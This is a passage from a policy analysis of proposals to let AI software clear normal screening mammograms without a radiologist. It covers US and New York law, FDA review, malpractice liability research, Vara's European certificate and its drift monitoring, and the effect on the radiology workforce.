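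If Congress did allow clearing, one of the FDA's existing rules would become harder to meet. To stay qualified, an interpreting physician must read at least 960 mammograms every 24 months. If software cleared 64 percent of scans, as in AITIC, a radiologist who read only flagged screening scans would need a pool of about 2,670 screened women, instead of 960, to reach that minimum. A big hospital could give the flagged scans to fewer radiologists, but a small clinic with part-time readers might not have enough patients.

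A hospital that violated the Act by clearing scans without a physician reading them could lose its mammography certificate as well as face fines, which the U.S. Code sets at up to $10,000 for each violation. The FDA can suspend a certificate before any hearing if the violation was intentional, as an official policy of clearing scans this way would be. If the FDA revokes a certificate, the owner may not own or operate any mammography facility for two years, so a violation at one hospital in an 11-hospital system could end breast screening at all of them.

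### Whether the FDA could approve an exception

The regulations contain a procedure that at first seems to help Katz's case. The FDA may approve an alternative to one of its quality standards if the alternative would be at least as effective in assuring good mammography and is consistent with the purposes of the Act. The applicant must also show either that the alternative applies too narrowly to justify rewriting the standard, or that its expected health benefit is so great that waiting for a rewrite would put people at unjustifiable risk.

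Any mammography facility may apply for an alternative to the standards, so Katz's hospitals could apply on their own. New York State could also apply for an alternative to the personnel standards, which include those on interpreting physicians. A software company could not, because manufacturers may apply only for alternatives to the standards on equipment and its testing. An approval normally covers only the applicant, so other hospital systems would have to file their own requests.

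An alternative replaces a standard in the FDA's regulations, but the physician requirement comes from the Act itself, and an agency can't waive by regulation what Congress has required by statute. The FDA could probably change how much training or practice a physician needs, but not drop the requirement for one. Katz's lawyers might reply that the purpose of the Act is good mammography, and that software which misses fewer cancers serves that purpose. This is a respectable argument for amending the Act, but it is weak as a reading of the current text, which explicitly requires a physician.

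A hospital chief who wanted to try the procedure would also struggle to supply the evidence. The applicant must support the claim of equal or better quality with data, but AITIC, the best trial of clearing so far, had two radiologists read each flagged scan.

### What the FDA lets mammogram software do

The FDA authorises medical software for a stated intended use, such as marking suspicious spots for a radiologist. Most radiology products reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA calls a successful 510(k) "clearance", a term unrelated to clearing a scan. The agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

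Products for reading images fall mostly into four types. Detection software marks suspicious spots. Diagnostic software characterises a spot that the radiologist has already picked out. A combined type does both jobs. Triage software moves urgent scans up the list. The FDA's device regulations define triage software as software that does not remove cases from the reading queue, and detection software as software that does not replace a radiologist's review. The definitions of the other two types leave decisions about diagnosis and care to the clinician.

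No product of these types may clear a mammogram alone. A developer that wanted to sell software for that purpose would have to ask the FDA for a new category. Developers are unlikely to do so while the Act requires a physician, because almost no American facility could use the product on mammograms. Congress, in turn, is unlikely to drop the requirement before there is authorised software to take over. A paper by FDA researchers on the utility of "rule-out" devices shows that the agency has at least considered how it would judge such products.

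A hospital also could not buy software authorised for assisting radiologists and use it to clear scans. Doctors may often use a device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed, but under the mammography regulations, every device used in mammography must have gone through the required FDA review for a device of that type "with that intended use".

The FDA has recently granted breakthrough device designation to software that drafts radiology reports. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a product from Aidoc that analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary text. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same status for that company's drafting software in November 2026. The designation gives a developer faster and closer contact with the agency during review, but not permission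 to sell. Software that drafts reports would fit into the Mammography Quality Standards Act much more easily than software that clears scans, since a physician could still interpret the images and sign the report. But if radiologists got used to signing drafts after a very brief look, it could become unclear in practice whether the physician or the software had interpreted the images.

### The petition to skip premarket review

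When Katz spoke, the FDA was already considering a request to loosen its rules on radiology software. Harrison.ai, an Australian developer, had petitioned the agency in October 2025, and the FDA published a notice of the petition on 29 December. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that a company that had already taken one product through 510(k) could sell later products without a new application if it monitored their performance and trained their users. For triage software, the earlier product would also have to be triage software. For the other three types of software, the earlier product could be any of those three types.

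The company's main argument was that American patients were missing out. It said developers offer far more AI findings in Europe and Asia than in the United States because each new American use requires another application.

Granting the petition would not have brought Katz's scheme much closer, because the exempt products would still have been of the four types that assist a clinician. The petition even proposed that manufacturers supply them only to sites whose training programmes took account of whether users could interpret the images without the software.

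The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, a week after Katz's panel. It objected that manufacturers would decide for themselves what their product's risks required, and the agency would have no way to evaluate their plans. It also said that one successful product doesn't show a company can make the next one well. Over several years, the agency had put on hold every application it later approved for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis product, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had authorised products. This is strong evidence that reviewers find real defects, though every product in that count eventually passed.

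One of the FDA's reasons applies directly to mammograms. The petition had argued that radiologists readily notice the software's mistakes. According to Carey, the FDA replied that in screening, a physician often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. A scan the software wrongly cleared would be even harder to notice, because no physician would look at it until the cancer was found some other way.

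The agency suggested that developers use "predetermined change control plans" instead. In these plans, the developer and the FDA agree in advance which software changes will not need a new application. They could one day be useful for clearing, since software may need a new threshold at a new clinic, as Google's did in Britain. Harrison.ai replied in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that it had never wanted to reduce safeguards, and that public commenters broadly agreed that American patients were worse off because of the gap.

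### What the radiology societies want

Two professional bodies commented at length on the petition. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and physicists, asked for ten changes if the FDA granted the petition, but did not oppose it outright. It wanted public summaries of each product's performance, a national registry to compare results between hospitals, and prior experience with the same kind of image and disease. It also insisted that the main users be physicians who could read the images unaided, and described the role of AI as "augmenting—rather than substituting for—expert clinical judgment".

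The Radiological Society of North America opposed the exemption in RSNA (2026). It warned that radiology software can miss a finding or delay a diagnosis without visibly malfunctioning, and that monitoring after a product goes on sale is too weak to replace review beforehand. The society also criticised the present rules. They rest on a 1976 law for devices that hardly change, and developers often have to freeze their software after authorisation even when an update would keep it accurate.

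Both bodies represent people whose work Katz wants to reduce, so it is not surprising that they prefer software that assists radiologists, but some of their points still hold. The College observes that when a radiologist disagrees with the software, she normally writes her own report without reporting the disagreement to the FDA's database of device problems. If doctors who look at the images rarely report the software's errors, the database would be almost useless for errors on images that nobody looks at.

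The College also suggested that if all users can read images unaided, the FDA might no longer need studies of whether the software improves their reading, and could rely on how accurate the software is by itself. This could help Katz, because a hospital would need such data to judge whether the software could clear images on its own.

The two societies had taken a firmer position in 2020. Ridley reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that their chairs wrote to the FDA after a workshop on AI in imaging, asking it to hold off on rules for autonomous AI, expressly including software that identifies normal examinations. They wrote that such software would have to be as safe and effective as the physicians it replaced, which was "a long way off". They wanted hospitals to gain wide experience with supervised AI first. They proposed that a better start for autonomous AI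 would be software that looks for undiagnosed conditions, such as osteoporosis, in scans taken for other reasons.

Part of that objection is out of date, because in 2020 nobody had run a prospective trial like AITIC and hospitals had much less experience with supervised products. The chairs' concern that software may not perform equally well in different hospitals is still sound, as Lunit's results at Emory show. The societies have a good case for testing each product locally, but six years on they would need newer evidence to show that software is still far from the required level of safety on two-dimensional screening mammograms.

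### New York's own rules

New York's licensing law treats diagnosing disease as practising medicine, which only people with a licence may do. A letter telling a woman her mammogram is normal comes close to a diagnosis. But legislators wrote the law for people, and how it applies to a hospital that sends out a result from software is unclear. Laboratory machines already count blood cells without a doctor looking at every sample. A hospital might argue that a cleared mammogram is the same kind of test result, though "no sign of cancer" is closer to a judgement than to a measurement like a blood count.

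If the licensing law does stand in the way, only the legislature can amend it, not the state health department, because it is a statute. The hospital code, which covers radiology among other services, consists of regulations that health officials can rewrite. Katz spoke of regulations, so he may have meant the code.

S7263, a bill before the legislature in 2025 and 2026, would make companies liable when their chatbots give advice that only a licensed professional, such as a doctor, may give. It probably wouldn't cover a program that scores mammograms, because such a program does not converse with anyone, though it might cover a chatbot that explained the result to the patient.

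State law matters more for the rest of radiology. The Mammography Quality Standards Act covers only X-rays of the breast, and no equivalent federal statute exists for chest or bone X-rays. New York would have more room to act on those images, though the FDA's limits on software and Medicare's conditions for hospitals would still apply. Katz's question to the other chiefs about "images" in general was therefore more relevant than his main example, mammography, where the evidence on clearing is strongest but a change in state law would achieve least.

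### Whether the law should require a physician

The official case for the rule starts with the difficulty of reading mammograms. The preamble to the FDA's *Mammography Quality Standards Act* (2023), a rule that updated the regulations, cites the Government Accountability Office's view that they are among the hardest X-ray images to interpret. A missed cancer can delay treatment and lead to an avoidable death, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The Act was meant to give every patient in the country the same minimum standard. These are good reasons to require a skilled reader, but they do not show that the reader has to be human.

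The better argument is that a hospital would struggle to notice if its software got worse. Suppose radiologists at a hospital read a random 5,000 of the scans the software had cleared. At AITIC's rate of 11 missed cancers among 19,917 cleared scans, they would find about 3. If the miss rate doubled, they would expect 5 or 6, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. A physician who reads every scan avoids this problem because she catches some of the software's misses as they happen. The College's national registry would help by pooling results from many hospitals, but a fault at one hospital could still go unnoticed for years.

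The case against the rule is that it regulates who reads a mammogram but does little to regulate how well. The facility must audit its results every year and calculate each physician's recall rate, cancer detection rate and share of positive results that turn out to be cancer. It does not have to calculate sensitivity, the share of cancers the physician catches. If it learns that a former patient has cancer, it must review her earlier mammograms, but many women will be diagnosed elsewhere and the facility may not find out. The law lets a radiologist who misses a quarter of cancers keep reading as long as she keeps up her training and reads enough mammograms, but it does not let software that misses an eighth replace her.

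This is a serious weakness in the Act. It also makes the present audit a poor safeguard for software that clears scans, because the danger there lies in the results reported as normal. Congress would do better to let the FDA waive the physician requirement for a particular product and type of scan, provided that the hospital follows up the women whose scans the software has cleared. On present evidence, the FDA would have good reason to refuse such a waiver for 3D mammograms, but it could change its mind when better data arrived, which it probably can't do under the Act.

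### Who could be sued over a cleared scan

When a radiologist misses a cancer today, the patient can sue her for failing to read the scan with reasonable care, and can often sue the hospital as well. If software had cleared the scan instead, no radiologist would have misread it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the legal literature, notes that traditional doctrine places liability on the clinician, and that the law will have to divide it among clinicians, developers, manufacturers and hospitals as the software becomes more autonomous. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent expected the radiologist to carry the legal responsibility for harm from AI, and 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

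The hospital would be the obvious defendant, because it would have chosen the software, set the threshold and decided that no physician needed to look. Its records would include the score and probably an estimate of how many cancers it expected to miss at that threshold. A patient's lawyer could present that estimate as proof that the hospital had knowingly accepted missing her cancer to save money. The hospital could use the same document to show that it had compared the software with its radiologists and found that patients as a whole would do no worse. In New York, the time limit for suing over a missed cancer generally starts when the patient discovers the mistake, so patients could sue years after the scan.

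A patient might also sue the manufacturer. If the hospital had used the product for anything other than assisting radiologists, the manufacturer could argue that it had sold it only for that purpose. The radiologist in charge of quality could be sued too. Federal rules require each facility to name a "lead interpreting physician" with general responsibility for quality assurance, and she might have to answer for thousands of scans that neither she nor any colleague had seen.

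Researchers have not tested how jurors would judge a hospital in such a case, but several experiments concern the radiologist who reads the flagged scans. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports one in which researchers at Brown University asked more than 1,300 people to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The participants read the same story, except for the information about AI.

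| What the jurors learned about AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its normal results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

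Jurors judged radiologists more harshly when AI had found what they missed. Under Katz's scheme, radiologists would see only scans that AI had flagged, so AI would have found nearly every cancer they missed. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, warned that missing something AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

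She would have a strong defence that a flag is weak evidence of cancer, because about 98 percent of the flagged scans in AITIC led to no cancer diagnosis. When the experimenters told jurors that half of the AI's alarms were false, support for the patient in the brain-bleed case dropped by 24 percentage points. Telling jurors that the figure was 98 percent might help her even more, although disclosing the false-alarm rate had a much smaller effect in the cancer case.

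The row on wrong normal results is less reassuring. Jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had agreed with the AI when they were told that only 1 percent of its normal results were wrong. But fewer than 1 percent of women in breast screening have cancer, so an AI that called every scan normal would be wrong less often than that. A hospital defending a cleared scan could quote an error rate like Lubarsky's 3 in 10,000, and jurors might well credit the AI for a low rate that partly reflects how rare the disease is.

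The order in which the radiologist works also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, with 282 participants and another missed brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75 percent of the jurors found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she had looked only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53 percent when she had looked both before and after it. Katz's scheme would rule out a look before the warning, since only flagged scans would reach her. A hospital could make her less certain that a scan had been flagged by mixing in scans that the software would have cleared. This would take up some of the saved time, but it would also provide a random check on the software's decisions, which is needed if it clears scans alone.

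Earlier studies of treatment advice had similar results. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults stories in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and the patient was harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. All of these experiments used short written stories, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation, so the percentages may not apply in a courtroom. Most real malpractice cases end in a settlement.

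But radiologists don't need a precise forecast to change their behaviour. In a survey of American breast imagers, which *Radiologist burnout* also cites, over 52 percent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Grayson Baird, one of the Brown researchers, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". So the safe course for a radiologist with a flagged scan is to recall the woman. If many radiologists did that, Katz's scheme would prevent fewer unnecessary recalls.

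## Europe's first certificate for mammograms no radiologist reads

Vara, the Berlin company behind the software in the PRAIM study, may now sell software in Europe that clears screening mammograms without a radiologist. On 2 September 2026 it announced that it had obtained the first certificate anywhere for this use in breast imaging. No national screening programme appears to have adopted the software by early December 2026, so there are no results from practice. But Vara has described how it would keep this use safe, which Katz, as reported, did not.

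### What the certificate covers

The certificate allows Vara's software to clear mammograms without a radiologist only in organised screening, in which a programme invites all women in an age group at fixed intervals. The software may report scans it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read each of the others. These terms come from the company's press release, *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), published by VI Partners, one of Vara's investors. The Next Web reports that the certificate does not cover women with symptoms or diagnostic work.

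Requiring "at least one" radiologist to read each flagged scan is less strict than the AITIC trial, where two did. A European programme could go from two readings of every scan to one reading of only the flagged scans. If the software cleared 57 percent of scans, the share it tagged as normal in PRAIM, the readings for 10,000 women would fall from 20,000 to about 4,300. None of the large trials has tested this arrangement, which is essentially Katz's.

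According to the release, Vara's product handles both flat and 3D mammograms and compares up to three earlier rounds of scans. The release gives no separate results for clearing 3D scans. Those results would be useful because most of the cancers that the software wrongly cleared in AITIC were on 3D scans, though AITIC tested a different product.

### How a European certificate differs from FDA authorisation

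A company needs a CE mark to sell a medical device in the European Union. For all but the simplest devices, a "notified body" must first assess the product. National authorities designate these bodies, which are often private companies. Vara's software is in Class IIb, the second highest of four risk classes. MedTech Dive describes this class as medium to high risk.

The US FDA reviews devices itself and normally publishes a summary of the evidence for those it authorises. Vara has not said which notified body assessed its software, and European law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest class. Outsiders therefore can't tell what rate of missed cancers the assessors accepted, or at what threshold, which is a serious gap when no radiologist will check the software's results.

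The FDA also asks for evidence that doesn't fit software that clears scans without a reader. Innolitics' *Transpara (2.1.0)* reproduces the agency's conditions for a version of the product used in AITIC, which include tests showing that physicians read better with the software's help. Software can't meet that condition on scans that no physician reads. The FDA could set different conditions, as it has for other autonomous software. In April 2018 it used its De Novo route, which is for new types of device, to authorise IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a clinician interpreting them. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* describes software that was certified in Europe before the mammogram software and reports normal chest X-rays alone.

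A CE certificate lets Vara sell its software, but programmes don't have to let the software clear scans, and national rules on who must read them still apply. An American authorisation would have even less effect on its own, because the Mammography Quality Standards Act would still require a physician to read the scans.

### Setting a threshold for each site

Vara says drift was a harder obstacle to certification than the algorithm's accuracy. Drift is a change in how well software performs after a clinic starts using it. A new X-ray machine, or an update to an old one, may produce images with slightly different contrast and so raise or lower the scores. The women being screened can also change, and Vara cites European programmes that are extending their age limits. The same threshold that was safe last year may then clear too many scans.

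Vara addresses this with a monitoring system named ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), which sets a separate threshold, or "operating point", for each screening site. Vara does not explain in its announcements how the threshold is set. One obvious way would be to run the software on a site's older scans with known outcomes and choose the threshold that clears the most scans within a fixed limit on missed cancers.

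A single site has few cancers from which to set the threshold. The 12 PRAIM sites each screened about 1,900 women a month, so two years of scans from an average site would include about 280 cancers. If the limit were 2 percent, the threshold would depend on the five or six cancers with the lowest scores, and one odd tumour could shift it noticeably. Vara can presumably use data from other sites to make the estimate more stable, but the threshold would then be less specific to the site.

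Once the AI starts clearing mammograms, ATMON tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, the condition of the computer system, daily performance, the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. If these move outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read every mammogram. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reports that the system can make this switch automatically. It also says ATMON ensures that the AI "always returns an accurate reading". This is wrong because monitoring can limit how long a fault lasts, but some women will have received their results before it is detected.

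The published descriptions do not give the limits, so readers cannot tell how many cancers a site might miss before clearing stopped. They also don't cover whether radiologists would then go back and read the scans the software had cleared in the preceding weeks. Radiologists clearly should, at least where a new machine had caused the problem.

Going back to full reading would also be difficult for a site that had reduced its staff. With 57 percent of 1,900 monthly scans cleared and one radiologist reading each of the rest, the site needs about 820 readings a month. Double reading every scan takes 3,800, so the site would have to arrange more than four times as many readings at short notice or make women wait.

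Vara's website, *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening*, describes ATMON as "run by us", with customers receiving findings and decisions in review sessions. The company that sells the software therefore helps decide whether it is safe to keep using. Vara has good reason to be careful, because a scandal would hurt it badly, but frequent stops would also hurt sales. A screening programme would be wise to insist on seeing the daily figures and on having its own power to stop the software from clearing mammograms.

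### Why missed cancers show up late

Some kinds of drift are easy to notice. Suppose a site does 450 scans a week and normally clears 57 percent of them, or about 255. Chance would usually move that number by 10 or so. If a new machine lowered the scores so that the site cleared 70 percent, or about 315, the change should raise an alarm within a week. The scores also arrive quickly. In the British test of Google's software at working clinics, the AI finished reading a median of 17.7 minutes after the scan, while the first human reading took more than two days, according to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*.

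But the share of scans the software clears is almost no guide to how many cancers it misses. Radiologists find cancer in only about 6 of every 1,000 women screened. If the software began to clear the scans of half those women, the share of scans cleared would rise by just 0.3 percentage points.

The cancer detection rate is more relevant, but at a single site it varies too much to reveal any but a very large fault. An average PRAIM site would find about 140 cancers a year. Radiologists in PRAIM found 1.7 cancers per 10,000 scans tagged as normal. At that rate, clearing such scans unread would miss about 2 of those cancers. If drift made the software five times worse, it would miss 11 and the site's total would fall by 9. Chance alone commonly moves a total of 140 by about 12 in either direction, so a full year of data would not reliably reveal the fivefold increase.

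Pooling figures across sites helps detect a fault they all share, but would not show one caused by a single site's new machine. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month, though The Next Web found a figure of 150,000 on another Vara page. If the software were clearing scans at all those sites, a fivefold increase in missed cancers everywhere would lower the monthly number found from about 1,500 to 1,400, which would be noticeable within a month or two.

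The table shows roughly when each kind of evidence would become available.

| Signal | When it is available | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment or software | the same day | a possible cause of drift |
| Share of scans cleared | within days | a general shift in the scores |
| Recall rate | within weeks | a change in the flagged scans or in how radiologists read them |
| Cancer detection rate | months, or years at one site | a large rise in missed cancers |
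| Interval cancers | up to two years, plus time to collect the records | cancers missed on cleared scans |

Interval cancers are the most direct evidence, but they are incomplete because a slow-growing tumour may cause no symptoms before the next mammogram. Vara's descriptions of ATMON do not list interval cancers, although the company's website says that monitoring is linked to clinical outcomes.

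ATMON will also have less information once clearing begins. Vara bases the system on seven years of monitoring and 7.2 million readings, but radiologists were also reading the scans for most or all of that time. When they found a cancer on a scan the software had tagged as normal, Vara could learn of the mistake within weeks. Clearing removes that check from the scans where it matters most. Having radiologists read a random sample of cleared scans would replace little of it, since at PRAIM's rate they would find about one missed cancer per 6,000 scans.

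Vara compares its scheme to an autopilot, which flies the long, steady stretches while pilots handle take-off, landing and emergencies. The comparison works for a broken machine or a sudden shift in scores, but not for a single missed cancer. A low score on a scan with a tumour looks the same as a low score on a healthy one, so no alarm prompts the radiologist to take over.

### The study behind the certificate

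In its release, Vara calls PRAIM, a study it funded, "an important evidence base" for the certificate. But PRAIM tested AI-assisted double reading, not AI clearing mammograms without a radiologist. The Next Web raised this objection and said programmes should remember the difference, but it did not conclude that the certificate is unsound.

Vara does not seem to have answered this objection directly. Its closest reply is in the release, where it stresses that PRAIM took place in ordinary clinics and excluded nobody. In the same release, co-founder Stefan Bunk credits the years of monitoring for a system that can work "without a second pair of eyes". Vara relies on PRAIM to show that the software works in practice and on ATMON to show that it will keep working.

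This answer is reasonable but incomplete. PRAIM found few cancers among the scans tagged as normal, and a trial of clearing would not necessarily have produced a very different number. But that count applies to an earlier version of the software at one threshold, and Vara sells software with adjustable thresholds. Vara advertises on its website that the product can write reports in advance for 80 percent of normal cases. If a programme cleared scans at a threshold that high, PRAIM's 1.7 per 10,000 would no longer be a reliable guide. PRAIM also can't show how radiologists behave when they see only flagged scans, or whether ATMON would stop clearing in time.

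Vara had already received a certificate in October 2025 for its software as an independent second reader, and it wrote that PRAIM had made that approval possible. PRAIM had not tested that use either, because two radiologists read every scan.

Alexander Katalinic of the University of Lübeck, who led PRAIM, has proposed a more cautious approach than the certificate allows. He told AuntMinnieEurope that the evidence from PRAIM and MASAI justified ending double reading by humans when AI is used. For scans tagged as normal, he proposed one human reading combined with AI. He presented the simulated 57 percent cut in workload if nobody read those scans as a potential saving.

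### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, classes medical devices like Vara's as "high-risk", which subjects them to its strictest requirements for permitted products. *Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. According to a summary by the European Commission, the EU's executive, people must also be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much.

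None of this requires a radiologist to look at every mammogram. For software that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, the Act does require two people to verify critical decisions, with exceptions for some police and border work. It has no similar rule for medical images. Letting software clear mammograms without a radiologist is therefore compatible with Article 14 if competent people can monitor the software's performance and stop it.

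ATMON's automatic switch is a safeguard, but whether it is enough is less certain. A programme would presumably also need staff who understood the signals and had the authority to act on them between Vara's review sessions.

The rule also doesn't apply yet. Vara wrote on its website that the Act "requires" a human to stay involved, but its press release correctly used "will require" for oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the date for products like medical devices at 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their developers change the design significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Vara's software could qualify for this exemption, for a period that would depend on when Vara significantly changed the design and whether its customers counted as public authorities.

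The requirement may never take effect for medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting them from the Act's high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the European Parliament and the member states rejected the exemption in their May 2026 agreement. But the EU is also revising its device rules, and another firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), expects the question to come up again there. Vara deserves some credit for building its oversight before the AI Act required it, but no regulator has yet tested ATMON against Article 14.

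### What programmes and radiologists have done

Vara wrote that screening programmes would not adopt clearing "tomorrow". In mid-November 2026, its website listed no programme that used clearing. The main obstacle is that screening guidelines either don't cover clearing or recommend something more cautious.

The July 2026 version of the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggests that programmes use AI to support two radiologists, and that they not replace double reading with a single radiologist supported by AI. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty. The guidelines do not mention letting AI clear mammograms without a radiologist, but the panel is unlikely to have accepted this, given that it was unwilling to rely on one radiologist with AI.

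However, the panel decided on those recommendations in July 2023, according to the European Commission, before AITIC, PRAIM or MASAI's final results were available. A renewed working group was due to start in October 2025. The group has good reason to reconsider the advice against a single reader, because MASAI has since tested one for most scans in a randomised trial. The case for allowing clearing is weaker, because it depends on AITIC and on calculations from archives.

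Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* reports that Italy's new national guidelines, from ten scientific societies, suggest using AI to decide which scans need two radiologists and which need one. The guidelines are not binding, and they advise against letting AI replace the second reader outright. The head of Italy's screening observatory urged local monitoring of accuracy. Under these guidelines, as in MASAI, a radiologist still reads every scan.

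Germany would be the natural place for Vara to begin, because the company says more than half of the national screening programme uses its software. Katalinic told AuntMinnieEurope that the programme's rules are over 20 years old and do not forbid additional examinations, so many radiologists use AI without extra payment. Officials are working on an amendment to include AI, but Christiane Kuhl, who directs radiology at Aachen University Hospital, said in the same article that the programme does not accept AI as a replacement for a radiologist's reading. Vara's large share of the German market is therefore evidence that radiologists use its software as an aid, but it does not show that they are ready to let it clear scans.

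Radiologists' societies do not appear to have responded formally to the certificate. Kuhl is president-elect of the European Society of Breast Imaging, and her own opinion, given before the certificate was announced, is close to Katz's. She said that autonomous AI "can and should be used to replace radiologists" in reading screening mammograms, with radiologists seeing only the positive ones. She called reading hundreds of mammograms without finding a cancer "an inhuman task" and said that algorithms do not get tired or bored.

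Kuhl was speaking for herself, in an article sponsored by Hologic, which makes mammography equipment. Her main evidence was that AI outperforms radiologists as a second reader, which does not show that it can safely be the only reader. Still, her view suggests that Katz's idea can appeal to radiologists as well as administrators, since she would gain nothing obvious from her profession having fewer scans to read.

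### Vara's scheme and Katz's

| | Vara's certificate | Katz's proposal, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Women covered | those invited by an organised programme | a hospital system's screening patients |
| Radiologists per scan today | usually two | usually one |
| Who reads flagged scans | at least one radiologist | a radiologist |
| Threshold | set separately for each site | not stated |
| Monitoring | equipment, daily performance, detection and recall | not stated |
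| Return to full human reading | when signals leave set limits | not stated |
| Other kinds of X-ray | not covered | included in some accounts |
| Next routine mammogram | usually after two years | after one or two years |
| Main legal or official obstacle | national screening rules and guidelines | federal law |

Both schemes treat a woman with a low-scoring scan the same way, so either would miss a cancer on that scan. If clearing stopped, Katz's hospitals would have less work to take back than a European site. At AITIC's rate of clearing, a return to single reading would nearly triple the number of readings at Katz's hospitals, while the number at a European site would more than quadruple.

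Katz could not simply buy Vara's scheme, even if Congress changed the law. RT Medical, a Brazilian radiology company, reports that Vara does not offer clearing in the United States and is concentrating on Europe. Another developer could build similar monitoring, but following up the women would be harder than in an organised screening programme, which keeps a list of the women it has invited and when each is due to return. Many programmes can also match their lists with cancer registries. A New York hospital could ask to match its patients with the state's registry, but it would still lose track of women who moved to another state, so some of the cancers its software had missed would never appear in the hospital's figures.

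## Other scans, and the demand for radiologists

Vara's certificate covers only breast screening, but Katz spoke of replacing "a great deal of radiologists". Even if Congress let his hospitals use software alone to clear mammograms, they would still need most of their radiologists. Clearing two thirds of American screening mammograms this way would free roughly 400 to 1,400 full-time posts nationally, while employers were advertising more than 4,300 vacancies in March 2026. Katz's broader claim could come true only if software also took over much of the reading of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Software certified in Europe can already clear some chest X-rays alone, but there is little public evidence of how many hospitals use it this way. General AI models still make basic errors on medical images.

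### What radiologists spend their time on

Morton's *What effect will AI have on the radiologist workforce?* describes a December 2025 analysis in which Curtis Langlotz and colleagues at Stanford University collected published estimates of how radiologists divide their time.

| Task | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Performing and reading scans | 66.7% |
| Talking to technologists, nurses, other radiologists and the doctors who order scans | 10.9% |
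| Deciding how the technologist should do a scan | 5.5% |
| Talking to patients | 0.2% |
| Questions about orders, and other work | 7.5% |
| Personal time | 9.1% |

The top row includes hands-on work such as biopsies, so reading alone takes somewhat less than two thirds of the day. Much of the data comes from academic hospitals, according to Mark Watts, an imaging professional who reviewed the analysis. Radiologists at a small community practice may divide their time differently.

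Screening mammograms are a small part of that reading. Americans have over 300 million diagnostic imaging procedures a year, including 84.5 million CT scans, according to Applied Radiology's *Academic Radiologists Look for Help from AI to Meet Demands*. FDA's *MQSA National Statistics* (2025) put mammography at 43.05 million procedures, including diagnostic mammograms, which women have because of a symptom or a recall. Assuming four fifths are for screening, there are about 34 million screening mammograms a year, or 11 percent of all imaging.

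Clinicians other than radiologists read some of the other 89 percent of scans. In 123 million Medicare claims from 2022, radiologists read 97.3 percent of CT scans, 91.0 percent of MRI scans and 76.6 percent of X-rays, but only 33.9 percent of ultrasound, according to *Imaging Market Share Analysis Shows 28% of Image Interpretation Performed by Non-Radiologists*. Their overall share was 72.1 percent. If that held for all patients, screening mammograms would be about 16 percent of the scans that radiologists read. Mammograms presumably take up a smaller share of their reading time, because a CT or MRI scan contains far more to examine.

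### How many posts clearing would free

An estimate of the posts takes four steps, and the third is the least certain.

1. There are about 34.4 million screening mammograms a year (80 percent of 43.05 million).
2. Clearing two thirds of them, slightly more than the software cleared in AITIC, removes 23 million readings.
3. Jones, in *Investing in Epsilon Health*, says the average radiologist reads 50 scans a day. If reading fills two thirds of an eight-hour day, that is 6.4 minutes per scan. A screening mammogram is usually quicker, so the table also tries 2 and 4 minutes.
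4. A full-time post is 220 eight-hour days, or 1,760 hours a year.

| Time to read one screening mammogram | Hours saved a year | Full-time posts freed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 770,000 | 440 |
| 4 minutes | 1,530,000 | 870 |
| 6.4 minutes (same as the average scan) | 2,450,000 | 1,400 |

The bottom row is almost certainly too high. The FDA's count is also approximate, because facilities report their numbers only once every three years. Imaging Technology News (2026) gives a total nearer 40 million. But no plausible correction would make the result a large share of the profession. The software would remove about a tenth of the scans radiologists read, and most of those are quick to read.

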